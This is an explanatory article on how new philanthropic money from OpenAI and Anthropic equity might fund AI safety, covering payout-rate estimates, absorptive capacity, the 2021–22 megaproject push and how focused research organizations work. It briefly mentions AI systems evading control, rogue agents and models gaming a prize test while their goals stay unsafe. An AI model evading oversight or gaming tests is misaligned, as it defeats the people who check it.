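# Focused research organizations and megaprojects for AI safety

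## The new money and the institutions it might build

Focused research organizations and megaprojects are two kinds of institution that people have proposed for AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. A focused research organization (FRO) is a time-limited non-profit with a full-time team, run like a start-up, that builds one defined tool, dataset or system for public use. In AI safety writing, a megaproject is a project able to spend about $100 million or more a year, though scholars of project management usually use the word only for projects that cost $1 billion or more in total. The proposals range from a dozen engineers building one dataset to a laboratory that could train models close to the most capable in existence.

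Interest in such institutions has grown because new money might fund them. AI safety has so far depended on a small number of donors. In 2026, the charitable claims on OpenAI and Anthropic became worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and even a small part of that would be more than existing safety organizations have ever had available.

### Ransohoff's estimate

The figure most people quote comes from *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, May 2026). Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, added up three pools of money and multiplied the total by a yearly spending rate.

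The largest pool belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns 26% of OpenAI. That stake is worth about $220 billion at a company valuation of $850 billion. Next are Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Ransohoff put their combined holding at 13% of a company then worth $900 billion, which makes the pledges worth a little over $90 billion. She based her figure for Anthropic's employees, whose gifts of stock the company matches, on an outside estimate of $20 billion to $40 billion, made when Anthropic was worth $350 billion. Scaling that range to the $900 billion valuation would give roughly $50 billion to $100 billion, and she chose $60 billion, near the bottom.

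The three pools total about $370 billion. If the donors spend 10% of that each year, they would spend $37 billion a year. Ransohoff also considered a higher case, in which both companies double in value and the donors spend 15% a year. That gives about $110 billion a year, which she rounded to $100 billion. Americans give around $600 billion a year to charity, so her range would increase that total by 6% to 17%.

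She called this napkin math and described the product as intended spending, which depends on the donors finding things they want to fund.

### How fast donors pay out

Most of the argument since May has been about the 10%. Ransohoff defended it by pointing to the vehicles that hold charitable money. Foundations pay out 5% to 9% of their assets a year on average, and donor-advised funds 20% to 25%. (A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity: the donor takes the tax deduction on paying in and recommends grants later.)

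Critics begin with how little wealthy donors have usually given. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a conversation from July 2026, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich said that in earlier waves of new wealth even the rich gave away only about 1% or 1.5% a year. Nick Allardice, who runs the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly, puts the base rate for the ultra-wealthy at 1.2% of assets. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) agrees with Allardice and cites the journalist Michael Kavate's observation that almost no major billionaires except MacKenzie Scott and Chuck Feeney have consistently spent 10% a year.

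The answer varies by a factor of ten depending on the rate used. The last column of the table below is based on a tenth of the money going to AI safety. This share is an assumption for illustration only, since these donors also care about global health, animal welfare, politics and the effects of AI on jobs.

| Yearly payout | Assets | Yearly giving | A tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $370 billion | $3.7 billion | $0.37 billion |
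| 1.2% | $370 billion | $4.4 billion | $0.44 billion |
| 1.5% | $370 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.56 billion |
| 5% | $370 billion | $18.5 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 10% | $370 billion | $37 billion | $3.7 billion |
| 15% | $740 billion | $111 billion | $11 billion |

The two sides are partly measuring different things. Allardice's 1.2% is a share of very rich people's total wealth, while Ransohoff's 10% is a share of money already set aside, or at least promised, for charity. The low rate best fits the founders, who still own their shares and can change their minds. It fits the OpenAI Foundation badly, because the Foundation is a charity and has no private use for its stake. Alexander Berger, chief executive of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, suspects that the Foundation will eventually become a private foundation, which US law would require to pay out about 5% a year.

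Applying a separate spending rate to each pool gives a middle figure. The Foundation would spend $11 billion a year at 5%, employees' donor-advised funds would add $9 billion at 15%, and the founders would add about $1.4 billion at 1.2% of their whole $117 billion. The total is roughly $21 billion a year, a little over half of Ransohoff's lower figure.

Even this may be too high for the first years. According to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, the OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. That is less than half a percent of $220 billion and below the sceptics' base rate. Reich also doubts that averages for donor-advised funds are very informative. The funds have no yearly payout requirement, the firms that run them earn fees on what stays invested, and an average payout of 15% to 20% can combine donors who empty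 their accounts immediately with donors who never do.

Berger thinks 10% "is not a crazy assumption" but that the range of possible outcomes is very wide. Reich himself gave a reason the rate could go higher. People who expect AI to transform the world within ten or twenty years have little reason to save their charitable money for afterwards.

### What can move by the end of 2026

Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, is now a public company. It sold shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, including the shares that options and similar claims would create. Trading began on 19 November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reported that the price closed at $97.17 on the first day and had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November.

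OpenAI had expected to go public in 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he thought it would be ready in 2027, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the listing will be in the first half of that year. The article, which names no source, also reports that OpenAI cut the target valuation for its current fundraising from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion after investors showed less interest than it had hoped.

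In October, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) also announced a Public Benefit Fund with 5% of the company's shares, a pool that did not exist when Ransohoff wrote. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Canelakes gives these values and terms for the Anthropic money. The value of the founders' pledge at the later price is calculated from the 1.69 billion shares they hold, a count given in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026).

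| Anthropic pool | Value at $87.64 a share | When it can move |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | About $74 billion | No timetable announced |
| Employees' pledges and the company's match | About $70 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Founders' 80% pledge | About $119 billion | Part from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

Adding the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake brings the total to between about $480 billion, using Ransohoff's valuation of OpenAI, and $590 billion, using the new target. The assets have therefore grown by at least a third since May. Ransohoff's 10% would now yield about $48 billion to $59 billion a year, and Allardice's 1.2% would yield about $6 billion to $7 billion.

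Very little of this is cash. Lockup agreements stop most holders from selling for up to 180 days, and the founders for up to 365. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that staff, however, could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. Some employees also have cash from February 2026, when Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares, as described in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* The founders' pledge is the least certain part. Anthropic calls the pledges voluntary and revocable in its listing documents, and the founders have not settled the timing or the recipients.

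A new institution that hopes to live on this money therefore has until about the middle of 2027 before large gifts are even possible. It would also depend on two share prices. The Next Web makes the uncomfortable point that a fall in AI stocks would shrink the budget for checking AI companies at the moment when checking them might matter most. (The conflict of interest in taking their money at all is a separate problem.)

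### The size of the field

AI safety is a tiny field relative to these sums. Stephen McAleese, who has published counts of the field on the forum LessWrong, estimated in September 2025 that it had about 1,100 full-time workers, up from his count of about 400 in 2022. About 600 of the 1,100 worked in technical research and 500 in policy and other work. The totals are rough because he builds them from a list of organizations and a guess at the staff of each, and the field has very likely grown since.

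Yearly funding is harder to pin down. Rough tallies put philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2024 at around $100 million, depending on what one counts, and spending has risen since then. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, acknowledges that it supplies a large share of the field's money. Berger says it is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). But about half of that goes to global health charities recommended by GiveWell, and the other half is split between AI, farm animals, scientific research and other causes. The OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion also spans several causes, including disease research. A few hundred million dollars for AI safety in 2026 seems reasonable, but it is only a guess.

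In November 2025 Coefficient awarded $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they are trying to evade it. The grant equals about a third of all philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2024.

The dispute over rates seems less decisive when the payout table is compared with the size of the field. At the sceptics' 1.2%, a tenth of the giving would be $440 million a year, enough to at least double the field's budget. Existing organizations might be able to absorb that, with some strain. At 10%, the same share would be $3.7 billion a year, or over $3 million for every person in McAleese's count, which is more than existing organizations could absorb, so new ones would have to be built. These figures depend on the assumption that a tenth of the giving goes to AI safety. If only a hundredth does, the sceptics' rate yields $44 million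 a year, which would make little difference to the field.

### Kinds of institution

Donors who want to spend large sums can choose among several kinds of institution. The table gives orders of magnitude that fit familiar examples, but real institutions often fall outside them.

| Kind | Typical budget | Headcount | Lifespan | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project grant | $50,000 to a few million dollars in all | 1 to 10 | 1 to 3 years | Papers, a prototype, a small dataset |
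| Focused research organization | $20 million to $50 million in all | 10 to 30 | About 5 years | One tool, dataset or system for public use |
| Research campus | $100 million or more a year | Several hundred | Open-ended | Discoveries and methods across a broad field |
| Large specialised laboratory | $50 million to several hundred million dollars a year | 100 to 500 | Open-ended, or renewed in stages | Sustained work on one problem, such as testing AI models |
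| Frontier-scale laboratory | Billions of dollars a year, or tens of billions | Hundreds to thousands | Open-ended | Models near the most capable in existence, and research on them |
| International big-science project | $1 billion or more a year | Thousands, counting visiting scientists | Decades | A shared instrument or body of data |

A research campus is a permanent institute with its own buildings, staff scientists and long-term private funding. The Arc Institute, a biology institute in California, spends about $150 million a year, according to Ransohoff's figures. The usual model for the international project is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which its member states fund jointly.

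Of the rows in the table, the specialised laboratory is where AI safety has the most to build. Redwood's grant would fund a laboratory costing $100 million a year for a little over four months. A frontier-scale laboratory would be much larger. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at its listing. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $16.96 billion and made an operating loss of $567 million, which implies costs of about $17.5 billion. Much of that goes on serving customers, which a safety laboratory would not need to do, but nothing else in AI safety is within two orders of magnitude of Anthropic's spending.

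Apart from any scientific reasons, donors may like larger institutions because funding them takes fewer staff. In Reich's experience, rich people in Silicon Valley want to be effective, to spend their money within their lifetimes, and to avoid hiring a large staff, and they can usually have only two of the three. He thinks they should give the money to intermediaries such as Coefficient. A $100-million-a-year laboratory would also suit them, since one decision would commit as much money as a hundred small grants.

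### Absorptive capacity

Such a laboratory might not use the money well. Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, says in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that putting philanthropic money to use is hard and "not an automatic step". The amount a field can spend in a year before extra spending does much less good than the spending before it is usually called its absorptive capacity.

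Suppose a field spends $100 million a year and produces 100 units of useful research. A second $100 million produces 70 more, because good teams can hire the people they had to turn away. A third produces only 20, because by then the experienced managers are supervising too many people and the remaining projects are the ones nobody was keen on. If a donor counts anything below half the original return as "much less good", the field's absorptive capacity is $200 million a year.

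At $300 million, the field produces 190 units, an average of 0.63 per million dollars, but the last $100 million adds only 0.2 per million. A donor who looks only at the field's total output will keep giving well past the point where more money adds little.

Capacity can also change. If a new laboratory trains its own managers and buys equipment that small teams could not share, the third $100 million might produce 60 units, and capacity rises to $300 million. If it instead fills its posts with the existing teams' best people, the field may spend the extra $100 million and get little more research that year than $200 million would have produced.

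## The case for large new safety institutions, premise by premise

If existing organizations will run out of good ways to spend the new money, someone could build organizations that can use it. This argument has five premises.

1. Much more money for AI safety is coming.
2. Existing organizations cannot use it at anything like the quality of their present work.
3. Some valuable safety work needs coordination that small groups lack.
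4. New institutions can find staff and managers in time to matter.
5. Building them does more good than the other uses of the money.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. The first two show only that there will be a surplus, which donors could instead spend on prizes or politics, or keep invested.

Geneva Global adds a caution from experience to the dispute over payout rates, noting that outsiders were similarly excited about the Giving Pledge fifteen years ago, donor-advised funds ten years ago and MacKenzie Scott's gifts five years ago. The effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, made nearly the same five-step argument in 2021, and enough of it played out to provide a partial test.

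### Megaprojects in effective altruism, 2021–2022

In July 2021, *Is effective altruism growing?*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism's causes, a sum that had grown by 37% a year since 2015. Donors were giving away about $420 million a year, or roughly 0.9% of the committed total. The following month the charity's chief executive, Benjamin Todd, called on Twitter for projects that could use $100 million a year (*Effective altruism needs more 'megaprojects'*, 2021). Most of the movement's projects at the time could use about $10 million at best. Todd argued that three megaprojects would do more good in total than ten medium-sized projects, even if the megaprojects were a third less cost-effective.

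Suppose the ten medium-sized projects spend $100 million and produce 100 units of good, while three megaprojects spend $300 million and produce two-thirds as much good per dollar, or 200 units. The megaprojects do twice as much good in total, but the extra $200 million adds only 100 units, half as much per dollar as the medium-sized projects. Todd's comparison therefore favours megaprojects only if nobody has a better use for that $200 million.

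A day later, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Megaprojects*, Nathan Young asked the forum's users which projects could grow to that size. The 56 answers included secure computers designed from the chip upwards, feature films about AI risk and a takeover of America's private prisons. The suggestion that looked most ready was to replace the MacArthur Foundation's funding for nuclear policy, a field it was leaving after giving more than $100 million. Another user noted that MacArthur had spread this over about five years, so replacing it would take only $20 million a year.

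That October, in the 80,000 Hours talk *The growth of effective altruism*, Todd said he did not know what the megaprojects should be. He also regretted the phrase "funding overhang", which had made money sound easy to get when funders were holding out for very good projects. In January 2022, the forum user MichaelA wrote in *Why and how to be excited about megaprojects* that the word "megaproject" describes a project's cost, which is not what anyone values.

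The FTX Future Fund (2022) then looked for such projects to fund. Its main donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. At its launch in February, the fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and up to $1 billion if it found enough outstanding opportunities. It particularly wanted projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

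By June the FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including $20 million for AI. All but 41 were for less than $500,000. Its open call drew more than 1,700 applications, and it funded 69 of them. The fund's staff rated the call "worse than expected" both at getting people to launch massively scalable projects and at attracting technology founders from outside the movement. Most of the interesting applicants already worked in these areas or belonged to the movement.

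Another team, about five people at the research organization Rethink Priorities (2022), worked to help create megaprojects that would spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They started by gathering a few hundred ideas, then cut the list to slightly more than 100, scored those, and completed 13 studies of about ten hours each. Well before FTX failed, the team had moved towards smaller projects, partly because cost-effective small projects were much easier to find. Linch Zhang, who led the team, also looked for someone to found a project on shelters against global catastrophes, but reported noticeably less progress than he had hoped.

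FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the Future Fund ended with it. Open Philanthropy announced in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that it was pausing most new commitments in its programmes on the long-term future, including AI risk, while it decided how far to raise its standards. Zhang wrote that the appetite for megaprojects had "gone down immensely".

Nobody built a megaproject in this period, so nobody learned whether one would work. The search for projects and founders went badly while money was still plentiful, which is weak evidence against the fourth premise. The open call gave people three weeks to apply, hardly long enough for someone with a good job to plan a large institution, and the fund had only begun trying to recruit founders directly.

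### Can existing organizations use the money?

*Most research/advocacy charities are not scalable* (Khorton, 2021), a forum post from the megaproject debate, explains that research charities stay small because desk-based organizations have little to buy except more staff. If half of such a charity's budget goes on employees who cost $200,000 each, it needs 250 of them to spend $100 million a year. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, spent about $6 million on its own work in 2020, while the Against Malaria Foundation spent $65 million delivering bednets.

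Khorton's ratio gives a rough test of the second premise. At that ratio, McAleese's 1,100 safety workers would use about $440 million a year. Spending $3.7 billion a year, a tenth of the giving at a 10% payout, would take more than 9,000 workers. Heavy spending on computing would lower that number, but probably not to 1,100.

Readers replied that research organizations can be huge, and pointed to the 19 American universities that each spend more than $1 billion a year on research. Khorton conceded that there were good counterexamples. The remaining objection was that organizations in the movement may be able to grow large eventually but not quickly, because, unlike universities, they often want recruits who already know the movement's ideas well.

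*How to actually spend billions on AI safety*, a 2026 essay from the blog The Counterfactual, also argues that research cannot absorb billions of dollars, because only a few thousand people work on AI risk. A contributor to the forum LessWrong, writing before Anthropic listed its shares, estimated that safety non-profits spend about $1 billion a year and will spend about $2 billion by the time Anthropic's shareholders can sell freely. The contributor also estimated that the opportunities still open are already several times worse than the average, and that doubling the spending would roughly halve their value again. The same writer guessed that $100 billion is available for AI safety. At $2 billion a year, spending that much would take fifty years, ignoring investment returns.

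The $1 billion baseline has no breakdown and is well above the few hundred million dollars that other tallies suggest for philanthropy. The figures for declining value are one person's judgement too. By contrast, The Counterfactual quotes Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, as saying that his team tripled its staff in a year, roughly tripled its grants, and thought the impact per dollar had stayed about the same. He was assessing his own team's work, so this is also weak evidence, but it suggests that good projects had gone unfunded because there were too few people to review applications. Coefficient's technical safety team gave out $140 million in 2025 with three investigators, or about $47 million each. Some of the apparent shortage of good projects may be a shortage of grantmakers, and hiring a few dozen would cost far less than building a laboratory.

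A stronger defence of existing non-profits comes from outside the field. *AI's new millionaires want to disrupt philanthropy* (Simkoff and Countryman-Quiroz, 2026) argued that donors should fund what already exists before trying to rebuild the sector. Its main evidence is MacKenzie Scott's giving, which has totalled more than $26 billion in large unrestricted gifts since 2019. In a three-year study by the Center for Effective Philanthropy, 90% of recipients reported stronger finances, larger programmes, less staff burnout and more capacity to innovate.

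Simkoff and Countryman-Quiroz have an interest in the answer, since one runs a job-training charity and the other sits on its board. The larger problem is that Scott's gifts are small relative to the sector they go to. They come to roughly $3.7 billion a year, spread over part of a sector that already receives about $600 billion, so they raise its income by around 0.6%. The same sum given to AI safety would multiply the field's budget several times over. Recipients' reports of better financial health also don't show whether the last dollar did as much good as the first.

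The second premise therefore looks true if several billion dollars a year arrive. It is doubtful at a few hundred million a year, and more grantmakers might be enough.

### Growing old organizations or founding new ones

Growing an existing organization has practical advantages, since it already has a payroll, some managers and a record that donors can inspect. Todd, replying to Khorton, added that fewer, bigger projects may be better if leaders are the scarce resource. Another participant in that discussion thought Redwood Research had a decent chance of growing past $100 million a year. Redwood's $36.6 million grant four years later was well short of that.

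However, organizations may have a natural size. In 2021, Todd found it striking that the movement's biggest projects from before 2015 were still among its biggest, despite the money that had arrived since. In his October talk, he said that many organizations, including 80,000 Hours itself, would struggle to use more than $10 million a year well. Donors also cannot expect an organization's leaders to take on work they don't believe in or have no experience of. A group that is good at designing experiments may be a poor choice to run a secure computing facility.

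Some writers responded to the 2026 forecasts by calling for people to found ambitious organizations immediately, with help from charity incubators. Experienced charity workers replied that founders need to have the money before they can begin, and that new organizations usually cannot use millions well in their first couple of years. The best way to get a large organization may therefore be to start a small one. This is a fair objection to giving a newcomer $100 million, but it also means that seed money has to come early. A team that starts in 2027 with $2 million could be ready for $20 million by 2029. If donors wait until new institutions are established before funding any, they will have only the old ones to fund.

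The sensible default is to expand organizations that are already doing well, as long as their leaders can say what the next hires would do. New institutions make more sense for work that does not fit inside any of them.

### Coordination

The third premise is that a group of ten to thirty people could not do some valuable safety work, even with ample money, because the parts of the work must fit one design or share one expensive facility. The premise also holds that several such groups could not do this work through ordinary cooperation. The argument needs this narrow claim because almost any research would benefit from more coordination.

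This premise would gain support if several small groups had tried for a specific result and missed it because they lacked shared data, tools or equipment. It would also gain support if company safety teams kept getting results that outsiders could not match with the same access to models and computing. It would lose support if small groups caught up once someone paid for their computing, or if voluntary standards let them combine their work without a common employer.

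The evidence so far is mostly anecdotal. Safety researchers outside the AI companies tend to say that computing power doesn't limit their work, while those inside say that having plenty of it is very useful. The outsiders may never have planned experiments that need it, or the two groups may do different work. A donor could find out fairly cheaply by giving several outside groups ten times their usual computing budget, plus engineers to manage it, for a year. Evidence from other sciences, such as the Human Genome Project, will apply only if safety work can be divided into parts in a similar way.

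### Staff and managers in time

The fourth premise is that a new institution can find a director and enough research managers in time for its results to affect how people build and govern advanced AI. The premise also requires the institution to add more to the field than it takes away, which it will not do if it simply hires the leaders of groups that were already productive.

Evidence for the premise would be a director and several team leaders who had agreed to join before the main gift, senior recruits from outside AI safety, and earlier safety organizations that had produced useful work within a year or two of starting. Long management vacancies would count against it, as would hiring mostly from existing safety groups, unless those groups quickly replaced the people they lost.

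How much time a new institution would have depends on how soon AI transforms society. Forecasts cited in Michael Dickens's review for Rethink Priorities give a 25% to 75% chance that this happens within five to ten years. An institution that receives its first large gift in mid-2027 and needs three years to build up would reach full strength in 2030. If the shorter forecasts are right, much of a ten-year research programme would come too late, and its founders would have to choose work that is useful before the institution is complete.

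### Other uses of the money

The fifth premise compares large new institutions with other ways to spend money on safety, and these alternatives are more concrete than they were in 2021. The contributor who wrote the fullest list, also on LessWrong, presented it as a set of fallback options for when better opportunities are gone, and said some might be bad ideas. One option is to pay very high salaries to draw AI company staff into safety work. The others are listed below.

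| Use | Amount it could absorb |
|---|---|
| Computing for safety research | About $100 million a year |
| Raising public awareness | At most about $500 million a year |
| Protective masks for everyone in the United States | About $3 billion, once |
| Residence permits for 100 foreign safety researchers | About $100 million, once |
| Rewards to AI systems that report misaligned behaviour | Almost unlimited |
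| AI agents that do safety research | Almost unlimited, once they can do it well |
| Paying AI companies to adopt cheap safety measures | No figure |

The entries with a yearly figure add up to $600 million a year, of which only $100 million is for research. The largest item is for protection against engineered diseases. Excluding salaries and the two open-ended entries, the projects on the list could use a few billion dollars from donors in total, but not billions every year.

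The Counterfactual prefers media and politics, which it says could absorb billions immediately because the industries that would spend the money already exist. But by the blog's own figures, matching the AI industry's political money would cost only $295 million: $105 million for its federal lobbying in 2025, $125 million held by an industry super PAC (a committee that can spend without limit on elections), and $65 million that Meta is spending on state politics. The film industry can absorb more than that, but a large budget does not guarantee an audience. A recent documentary about AI risk took $713,480 at American cinemas, or about 64,000 tickets. US law also bars charities from paying for election campaigns, so money held by the OpenAI Foundation or in donor-advised funds could not be spent on them.

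Even so, the first $100 million might do more good if spent on advocacy than on a new laboratory. The CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for AI safety, spent only $310,000 in 2025. Dickens focused on advocacy because it is so neglected. The review's summary puts spending on getting safety ideas adopted at less than 10% of spending on research, and he cites a LinkedIn count that found three governance researchers for every governance advocate. He made no serious attempt to measure the funding himself and has no background in policy. But the AI industry spent more than 300 times as much on federal lobbying in 2025 as the Fund spent, a gap wide enough to be clear without precise measurement. Still, advocacy could run out of good uses for money long before it received $3 billion.

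Prizes and purchase guarantees avoid the staffing problem, because the donor pays for a result without choosing who will produce it. The $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight drew more than $100 million of spending by 26 teams. Five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines that met a set standard, and manufacturers supplied them. Both schemes depended on a target that outsiders could check. AI safety has some such targets, such as a secure computing cluster built to a published specification. A prize for making a model's goals safe would need a winning condition that is much harder to write, and a badly written one would reward teams for passing the test even if their models' goals were unsafe.

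Donors can also save their money for later. Saving looked attractive to many in 2021, but the FTX fortune disappeared before Bankman-Fried had given most of it away. Donors might save today because AI systems may soon do safety research themselves, which would let money buy research with much less hiring. The LessWrong contributor who estimated the growth to $2 billion thinks this could become one of the few uses of money with almost no upper limit, but is unsure that donors could spend even $10 billion on it effectively. People would still have to choose the problems and check the results, so a donor who plans to buy AI labour in bulk has a reason to start funding a few teams now that are learning how to supervise it.

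## What a focused research organization is

The FRO began as an answer to the coordination problem in the third premise. In the late 2010s, several researchers in Ed Boyden's laboratory at MIT wanted to map every connection between the neurons in a mouse's brain. Such a map is called a connectome. They could find no existing kind of institution suited to the work, so one of them, doctoral student Sam Rodriques, proposed a new kind in the last chapter of his thesis.

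Rodriques (2019), in *Mapping Cell Types, Dynamics, and Connections in Neural Circuits*, imagined three university laboratories working together on a connectome. The first prepares the brain tissue, but realizes that it can publish its labelling method without the others, so it spends a year studying schizophrenia to give the paper a scientific finding. The second invents a new microscope instead of improving an existing one, because only a new one would lead to a paper. In the third, the student writing the image software begins to doubt that she will be first author and switches to another project. Two years later, all three laboratories have published well but are no closer to producing a connectome.

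Rodriques also cited a real case. In 2016 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, divided $100 million among three teams to map small pieces of mouse brain. By Rodriques's account, the Allen Institute, which is independent and has its own career staff, seemed to have scaled up its imaging as planned with $18.7 million. A group of three universities and a research institute, with a similar sum, had produced several mostly unrelated papers. He compared two teams before either had finished, and his own laboratory belonged to the one he found had done worse.

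His remedy was to put everyone under one employer. An FRO would have full-time staff paid close to industry rates, leaders with no academic post, and a board that judged progress by metrics chosen at the start. It would close after three or four years.

Rodriques cared a good deal about which metrics the board used, and preferred to measure how fast a team could work rather than how much it had finished. Suppose a team spends five years improving its methods and then maps a tenth of a cubic millimetre in one day. At that speed it could map a whole mouse brain in 5,000 days, or about 14 years. A team that spent the same five years mapping one cubic millimetre with existing methods would have mapped ten times as much, but would need 2,500 years for the whole brain.

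### From thesis to working model

Adam Marblestone, a research scientist who had worked in the same laboratory, took the idea outside neuroscience. According to MIT (2025), he interviewed scientists in dozens of fields in 2020 and found similar gaps in most of them. That September, *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine* (Rodriques and Marblestone, 2020) proposed that the next US administration set up 16 FROs for about $1 billion. Each would have a chief executive and a fixed term, which the government would renew only in exceptional cases.

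Philanthropists were the first to support FROs. In 2021 Marblestone, Anastasia Gamick and the former White House official Tom Kalil founded Convergent Research, a non-profit that helps launch FROs and oversees them. In 2022 Marblestone and colleagues published a comment in *Nature*, "Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups". *For-Profit Micro Focused Research Organizations* (Wagen, 2023) gives the range that people had in mind shortly after the comment, and *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (Marblestone and Gamick, 2025) gives the most recent figures.

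| Version | Budget for each FRO | Duration | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis, 2019 | $15 million | 3 years | 10 to 15 |
| Policy memo, 2020 | $25 million to $75 million | 5 to 7 years | No figure |
| Wagen's account, 2023 | $20 million to $100 million | 5 years | No figure |
| Convergent's working range, 2025 | $20 million to $50 million | 3 to 7 years | 10 to 30 |

The top of the range has halved since 2023, and Convergent now presses founders to work out how lean they can be.

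The purpose of an FRO has shifted too. In the thesis, an FRO existed to develop a technology until companies could take it over, and its parent body would keep shares in those companies to pay for the next FROs. Convergent's FROs may still spin off companies, but they exist to make public goods. *Focused Research Organizations* (Wu, 2023) describes these as "neither profitable nor publishable", such as a dataset that thousands of scientists would use but no journal would accept as a discovery.

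### Finding a problem and testing it

Convergent looks for missing tools by running workshops, paying fellows to write white papers and asking scientists what holds their field back. Its staff borrow the idea of a "tech tree" from strategy games, in which a player needs basic technologies before more advanced ones, and they look for gaps among the basic ones. They found one in mathematics, where Convergent backed Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Convergent also runs open calls. One, with the British research agency ARIA, drew nearly 100 applications, and five teams won places on a six-month residency to develop their ideas, which include hardware for enforcing rules on AI.

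The next step is to ask whether any existing institution could remove the bottleneck. Convergent Research's *Get involved* lists the proposals that most often fail this test:

- A professor wants to do what the laboratory already does, with more money.
- A founder has an idea for a company and would like non-profit funding for it.
- Someone wants to hire 20 excellent researchers and let each choose a project.
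- A team wants to attack the most famous problem in its field directly, when a dull but useful tool might help the field more.

A suitable project usually needs many engineers at industry wages, or a lot of work that nobody could publish. Convergent also screens projects for risks to society and has turned down three or four possible FROs for that reason.

In *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, an interview with the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Marblestone said that a project probably isn't an FRO if an existing institution could do it "just with more money", and that founders should be able to say what they will build. Much AI safety work would not meet this standard. A research group that wants ten more researchers or a bigger computing budget needs a larger grant, and creating a new institution would only delay its work.

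### From launch to closure

Convergent introduces founders to donors rather than funding FROs itself. A proposal goes forward only if a donor is interested, so the FROs that exist reflect donors' preferences as well as scientific need. A gift of $10 million or more can anchor a new FRO. Donors who give $1 million or more can join an anchor donor, often on condition that the project makes adequate progress. The founders then write a long technical proposal, which outside experts review. Convergent tries to raise most of the budget before launch, because a team has little time to look for money while it is building.

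The founders need scientific, technical and managerial skills between them, and the core staff work for the FRO full-time. Marblestone advises founders not to settle their exact roles too early, since roles tend to change once people start working together.

Convergent has changed its mind most about milestones. Its early proposals set specific numerical targets, following the contracts of DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. Marblestone and Gamick found that teams could not forecast the right targets years ahead and learned most from things that went wrong. For example, a team that had promised to reach a microscope speed by its third year might keep pursuing it after discovering that tissue preparation was the real obstacle. Start-up measures such as revenue and number of users were little help either, because a team can make progress on a research tool long before anyone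 uses it.

Convergent now asks each team to set a fixed final aim, which it calls a North Star. Teams revise their near-term goals several times a year. They also set go/no-go points, when they test the premise of the project and may decide to end the project early.

This flexibility also lets a team hide a failure by rewriting its goals. Rodriques wanted metrics fixed at the start so that a board could see whether a team was succeeding. The go/no-go points protect a donor only if they stay fixed when other goals change and someone outside the team enforces them.

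Convergent, the parent body, does much of that work. Its people sit on the FROs' boards, deal with funders, and step in when a team needs a new strategy or different executives. It also provides some shared services, such as human resources. Marblestone and Gamick call this role "mission control" and think FROs need it. They run Convergent, so they have an interest in this view, but a team of 20 would struggle to do all this itself.

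From the beginning, each FRO plans where its work will go when it closes, whether to a lasting foundation or other non-profit, a government body, a company, or some mixture. A brain-mapping method might become part of a large public programme, while free software might need only a small non-profit to maintain it. If a company takes over the technology, academics and non-profits can still use it for free in research. Each FRO also recruits a committee of outside experts to help find users, because a working tool that nobody adopts counts as a failure. Marblestone told MIT that people should judge FROs over about ten years, which is longer than any of them is meant to last.

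### How an FRO differs from its neighbours

Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, labels three kinds of independent laboratory in a proposal for federal funding, *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs*. An X01 is an open-ended institute whose funder backs people and lets them choose their questions. An X02 is an FRO, or something close to it, funded to work on a particular bottleneck. An X03 is an organization like Convergent that finds and supports other teams. The table compares them with more familiar arrangements.

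| Institution | What the funder backs | Who does the work | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic centre | A theme and a group of professors | Separate laboratories, staffed largely by trainees | When the grant runs out, though the laboratories continue |
| Start-up | A product that customers will buy | One team, usually with shares in the company | No set date |
| ARPA programme | A technical goal and a manager to pursue it | Teams at existing universities and companies | When the contracts end |
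| Open-ended institute (X01) | Outstanding people | Staff scientists following their own questions | No set date |
| FRO (X02) | One bottleneck | One full-time team | A date close to one set at launch |
| Parent body (X03) | Good judges of people and ideas | Staff who launch and oversee other teams | No set date |

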